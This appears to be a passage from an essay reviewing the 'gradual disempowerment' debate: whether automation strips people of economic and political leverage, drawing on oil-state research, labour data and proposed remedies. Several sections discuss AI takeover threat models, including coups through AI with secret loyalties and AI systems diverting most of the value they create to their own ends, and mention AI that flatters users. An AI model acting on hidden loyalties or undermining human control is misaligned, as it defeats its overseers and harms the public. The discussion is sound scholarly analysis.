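| Cost of the pension demand | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| How long the reserve lasts | About three weeks | Six months |
| Cheaper choice for the state | Concede | Refuse |

The first figure is probably too low, because a general strike would also shut down companies and cut the other taxes they pay. The second assumes that the automated companies keep running. If the remaining workers include the technicians who maintain power stations and data centers, a strike could stop the other $9 billion as well. Their wages would then be a small part of the state's revenue, but their work would still be critical, like the bakery's yeast. So a few groups of workers might gain leverage for a time while most people lost it.

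Growth also complicates the example. If automation raised revenue tenfold, to $100 billion a month, the 10 percent from wages would be $10 billion, and a strike would cost the state more than it did before. The state would probably pay for the pensions. But it would still collect 90 percent of its revenue during a strike, so it could afford to outlast the unions if they demanded something it cared more about refusing, such as new elections.

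### Who gains the leverage that people lose

A state that no longer depends on workers may come to depend on others. Drago and Laine expect leverage to pass to states, AI labs and owners of capital. They compare the labs to rentiers because the labs would collect a charge on nearly all economic activity by selling the systems that replace workers. Owners of land, energy and chip factories would also gain, because automated companies would still need all three. Today even a rich investor has trouble finding and keeping talented people, but once money can buy copies of an AI that does the same work, capital is worth more and talent much less.

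*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about a deliberate seizure of power by a small group, such as the heads of a government or an AI company. Coups have needed many people to cooperate, or at least not resist. The paper describes three ways AI could make this unnecessary: AI workers loyal only to a leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at tasks such as planning or hacking. Such a coup could happen before AI had replaced most workers, since replacing enough soldiers and officials might be sufficient.

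Drago and Laine are less sure that coups will get easier. An AI army needs fewer people to go along with an order, but its makers can program in limits on its use, which may restrain it more than social norms restrain soldiers.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, argues that people can lose leverage without any other person gaining it. Competition might leave company owners and heads of state little choice but to hand more decisions to AI, even if they kept their positions. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they say only that they expect people to control the most powerful institutions "at least for a while."

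The three arguments imply different warning signs. A state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would fit *The Intelligence Curse*, a leader with sole control over military AI would fit *AI-Enabled Coups*, and executives who wanted to slow down but could not would fit *Gradual Disempowerment*. Several signs could appear together, and in *New 80k problem profile* Hadshar says she wishes the relative importance of the three dynamics were clearer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is some evidence that labs do not yet rival states, though Drago and Laine think they might.

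### Lab staff who automate their own work

AI researchers may be among the first workers to lose leverage this way, though they now have an unusual amount. In November 2023, employees' threat of mass resignation helped bring Altman back to OpenAI. Brookings' *Researchers united* suggests that technical staff at AI labs may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and reports that lab executives agree in private. A small number of committed employees can influence what a lab builds. Labs also struggle to keep researchers. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading ones, and several soon left, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

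In resource dependence theory, this power comes from what the staff do for the lab. Nienhüser summarizes Pfeffer and Salancik's view that power inside an organization goes to whoever can handle its critical problems. Legal departments, for example, gain influence when changes in the law threaten the firm. An AI lab's critical problem is building better models. If AI systems come to do most of that work, influence should shift to the managers who decide what those systems work on and how much compute they get.

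Axios reports that some AI researchers already think they have limited time left to command a premium for their expertise. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that if researchers automate their own work, they will lose their leverage first and everyone else will lose theirs afterward. Partial automation could temporarily give more leverage to the few people who can direct and check the AI systems, if they become harder to replace.

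Safety researchers may have less time. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a threat to leave works only if leaving would cause a problem the lab cannot otherwise solve. It suggests that safety talent may stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months. The post supports this forecast with a hypothetical in which AI does 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's work. It also raises the possibility that labs fund safety research mainly to keep star researchers who work on other projects happy. If so, automating those researchers' work would weaken the labs' reason to fund safety research, even if AI could not yet do safety research.

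Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK have voted to unionize, which Obsolete describes as a first for a frontier AI company. To stop management from replacing its members with AI, the union would have to win a say over automation while the lab still needs them.

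## Objections to that argument and the evidence on each disputed point

Few critics deny that automation would take away most workers' leverage. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about who would hold that leverage afterward, and about whether people would keep their legal rights after losing it.

### Whether control ends or changes hands

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a small part of humanity would still hold economic power after automation. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest.

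Davidson says much the same about politics. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If their AI systems truthfully warned them that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reasons to make a deal. He guesses that, if developers can make AI do what they intend, an extreme concentration of power is ten times more likely than all humans losing control.

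Resource dependence theory supports him on this point. Automated companies would still need resources such as compute and energy, so the owners and regulators of those resources would replace workers as the outsiders who can make demands.

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that no human group stays in control requires a further premise that owners and officials would keep their titles but lose their discretion. Kulveit defended this premise in the comments on Davidson's post, pointing out that the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in it. He expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and he expects the state and its citizens would fight that.

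Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a more peaceful example in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. But in both examples the power went to other people, members of Parliament in the first and factory owners in the second.

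AI could end human control altogether only if its goals differed at least somewhat from its owners' and competition stopped the owners from taking decisions back. Davidson himself describes a world where this happens. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and anyone who wants to keep up must use AI systems that divert more than 99 percent of the value they create to their own ends. The rivals cannot agree to stop because none will let the others inspect its AI. He finds this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects fewer people to hold power, which would make a deal easier. A coauthor of the paper replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth followed by AI control.

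Owners would also need their wealth to keep pace with the economy. If people owned everything at first and their holdings grew by 5 percent a year while the economy grew by 10 percent, after 30 years they would be more than four times as rich but would own only a quarter of the economy. Davidson answers that people could have AI systems invest for them and earn the going return. A defender of the paper objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. In any case, a rule that keeps out ordinary investors mainly benefits richer ones, which again points to power concentrating among people.

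### Votes, law and property without labor

Retired people seem to be a counterexample to the argument, since they do little paid work yet vote, own property and collect pensions. Matthew Barnett made this comparison in the discussion of Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper. He argued that retirees live on savings, investments and government welfare, and that everyone could do the same after automation. He added that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined and relies on the law for protection.

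Kulveit and colleagues reply that formal rights rest on the state's need for people's cooperation. Retirees live among workers who staff the courts, fund the pensions and expect to retire one day. The retirees' case shows that one group can keep its rights while others supply the labor, but it does not show whether rights would last if nobody did. Habit and moral belief may also protect pensions, and the example cannot separate their effects from that of the workers' leverage.

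Kulveit argued that people living on investments would rely more heavily on the state to enforce their ownership. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on enforcement. The reply was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before any such loss. The danger would come once land or energy became scarce and governments started to see human use of them as wasteful. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small income from property forever.

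Barnett also questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. AI systems might also deserve moral consideration. Duvenaud responds that people should decide for themselves whether to accept such a loss rather than leave the decision to competition.

### What oil-rich states show

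States that live on oil revenue offer a closer test than retirees do, because most of their citizens contribute little to the budget. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. That contrast fits the argument about labor, since farming employs many more people than mining per dollar of exports. It also fits a simpler explanation, that mining revenue tends to go to the state and farm revenue to private sellers.

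Ross tested three explanations for why oil might hinder democracy. First, governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend on patronage, which weakens demands for accountability. Second, they can pay for stronger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually favor democracy. Only the first explanation depends on the link between taxes and representation, and some specialists doubt that link. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had produced revolts but no pressure for democracy.

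Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the method behind such findings. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that made them authoritarian in the first place. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the oil producers' rate, or five times if the threshold is $500. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized oil profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

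Their reply is persuasive about the long period when few countries produced much oil, but it has not settled the dispute. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on whether the state itself collects the money, and many countries might not collect much from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreigners own the AI and take its profits abroad. In the long run, corporate tax and a requirement to do more of the computing domestically each raised almost nothing. A levy on AI revenue raised much more. Without one, such a country would look more like an oil producer before the 1970s, with foreign companies keeping the profits and the government still dependent on what its citizens could pay.

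The comparison with oil is imperfect in other ways. Andersen and Ross studied whether authoritarian states became democratic, so their results provide little evidence about whether an established democracy would decay. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and full automation would remove that need too, so the oil evidence may understate the danger.

### Why states built schools

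Kulveit and colleagues cite mass schooling as something states provided because they needed their citizens. One of their sources, Agustina Paglayan's 2022 article *Education or Indoctrination?*, supports a different version of the claim. Paglayan argues that governments built public school systems after mass violence had threatened the state, more to teach future citizens to accept its authority than to train skilled workers.

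This weakens the idea that education was a reward for economic usefulness. But a state that fears revolt still depends on its citizens to stay peaceful. That dependence could outlast the need for labor, because people without jobs could still block roads and would have more time to do it.

The state could respond with concessions, as striking unions would hope, or with schooling designed to produce obedience. Duvenaud expects repression. He thinks governments could not tolerate protest as they do today if 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to take part, and they would no longer need to let people move around freely for work. On this view, people would lose their freedom because they could still cause trouble. The state's ability to suppress them would then depend more on automated policing than on automated offices and factories.

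### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological case against the argument. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that would slow it, and that they treat the public as onlookers. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

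Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may find it easier to organize. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops, possibly before it arrives.

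The criticism is fair in that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about organized conflict, beyond suggesting that automated security forces could contain it. However, Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers often had only a brief effect, and employers still needed labor at the time. His examples of resistance don't show that it succeeds. He also leaves open which of his mechanisms would be decisive and when, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out.

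Timing is central to this dispute. Davidson argues that much of the work can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, gives a reason to doubt this. Its main example is a city that organized crime gradually takes over. The criminals frighten witnesses and corrupt the police, so each gain makes the next one harder to stop. The point of no return comes well before the worst harm, while the victims still have considerable power.

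*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. In this account, AI systems direct resources to whatever attracts the most attention, and careful human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. Institutions then delegate more to AI, and people lose the skills to judge the results and eventually the ability to contest them. This partly answers the objection that the argument is vague, but the mechanism remains a hypothesis. One test would be whether officials who delegate more decisions to AI become worse at spotting its mistakes.

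### AI systems that act for individuals

Davidson suggests that many of these problems would disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such AI delegates. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, work out how the bill would affect its user, and find others who want the same amendment.

In terms of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, this would make a demand harder to miss and compliance easier to check, but it would not give the state a reason to comply. If a million delegates filed a well-argued demand for higher pensions, the government, which would also have capable AI, would lose nothing by refusing unless it needed the votes, money or cooperation of the people they represent.

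Delegates would also have to represent people faithfully. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that deferring to AI is harmful when it leads people to a distorted view of reality or to judgments that are not really their own, but not in itself. If teams of people and AI systems drifted from human values in this way but outperformed people working alone, they could take over economically and culturally important work. Davidson considers a related danger, that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. A citizen whose delegate runs on a company's servers also becomes dependent on that company.

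### Whether institutions need less labor yet

Evidence from 2026 shows weaker demand for some young workers but no general collapse. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

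Expectations of automation may explain some of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies will invest less in people's skills once they believe a task will soon be automated. Junior workers need the most training, so if the prediction is right, companies could hire fewer of them before AI can do the work.

The labor share had been stable for more than a century in the cited data, but those data are from 2024 and too old to show the effect of recent AI systems. Even a stable share would not refute the argument. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, which makes the argument hard to test early.

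None of these studies measures whether governments have become less responsive to people. A company can stop hiring graduates while the state still depends on older workers' taxes. Responsiveness can also be low when labor is essential. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites. Gilens and Page's interpretation is open to debate, but the finding suggests that being useful to the economy does not guarantee political influence. To test the argument directly, researchers would need to check whether responsiveness fell further where governments came to rely less on taxes from work.

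### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The last column of the table gives a judgment on whether each response would give people back something an institution needs. Those judgments apply resource dependence theory and do not come from the paper.

| Response | Examples | Whether it restores leverage |
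|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss of influence | AI's share of GDP; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | No, but it could warn people while they still have leverage |
| Limit AI's influence | Required human oversight; limits on AI owning assets; taxes on AI revenue | Oversight can, if people may refuse; taxes mostly provide income |
| Strengthen people's influence | Faster democratic processes; laws people can understand; AI delegates | Partly, by helping people coordinate |
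| Align whole systems | Research on how institutions that include AI could keep serving people | No, since it tries to make leverage unnecessary |

A company might report that its managers make all major decisions even if they approve whatever an AI recommends. Counting how often they reject its recommendations would be more informative, although a low number could also mean that the recommendations were good.

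Taxes could pay for a decent life without giving people any power over the state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the units of data that AI models process, and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper supports this warning by claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia. Ross's account suggests a different risk, that the government keeps people comfortable enough not to demand a say.

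Under Davidson's variation, the state would use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would make people more independent because their income wouldn't rely on a new payment each year. The state would still have to protect their investments, but it would have to seize them visibly to take them away, while it could shrink an annual payment in an ordinary budget. Neither Davidson nor Kulveit and colleagues propose giving citizens joint control of chips or power stations, which would come closer to replacing the leverage that labor once provided.

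Requiring human oversight is the most direct way to give people leverage. If the law says that a person must approve an eviction or a military strike, the institution needs that person's consent again. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. Davidson objects to the approach itself because he thinks that, once there is strong evidence that AI is aligned, keeping people in charge would usually lead to worse decisions. His objection applies less to a veto, since someone can refuse an order to fire on a crowd without planning the rest of the operation.
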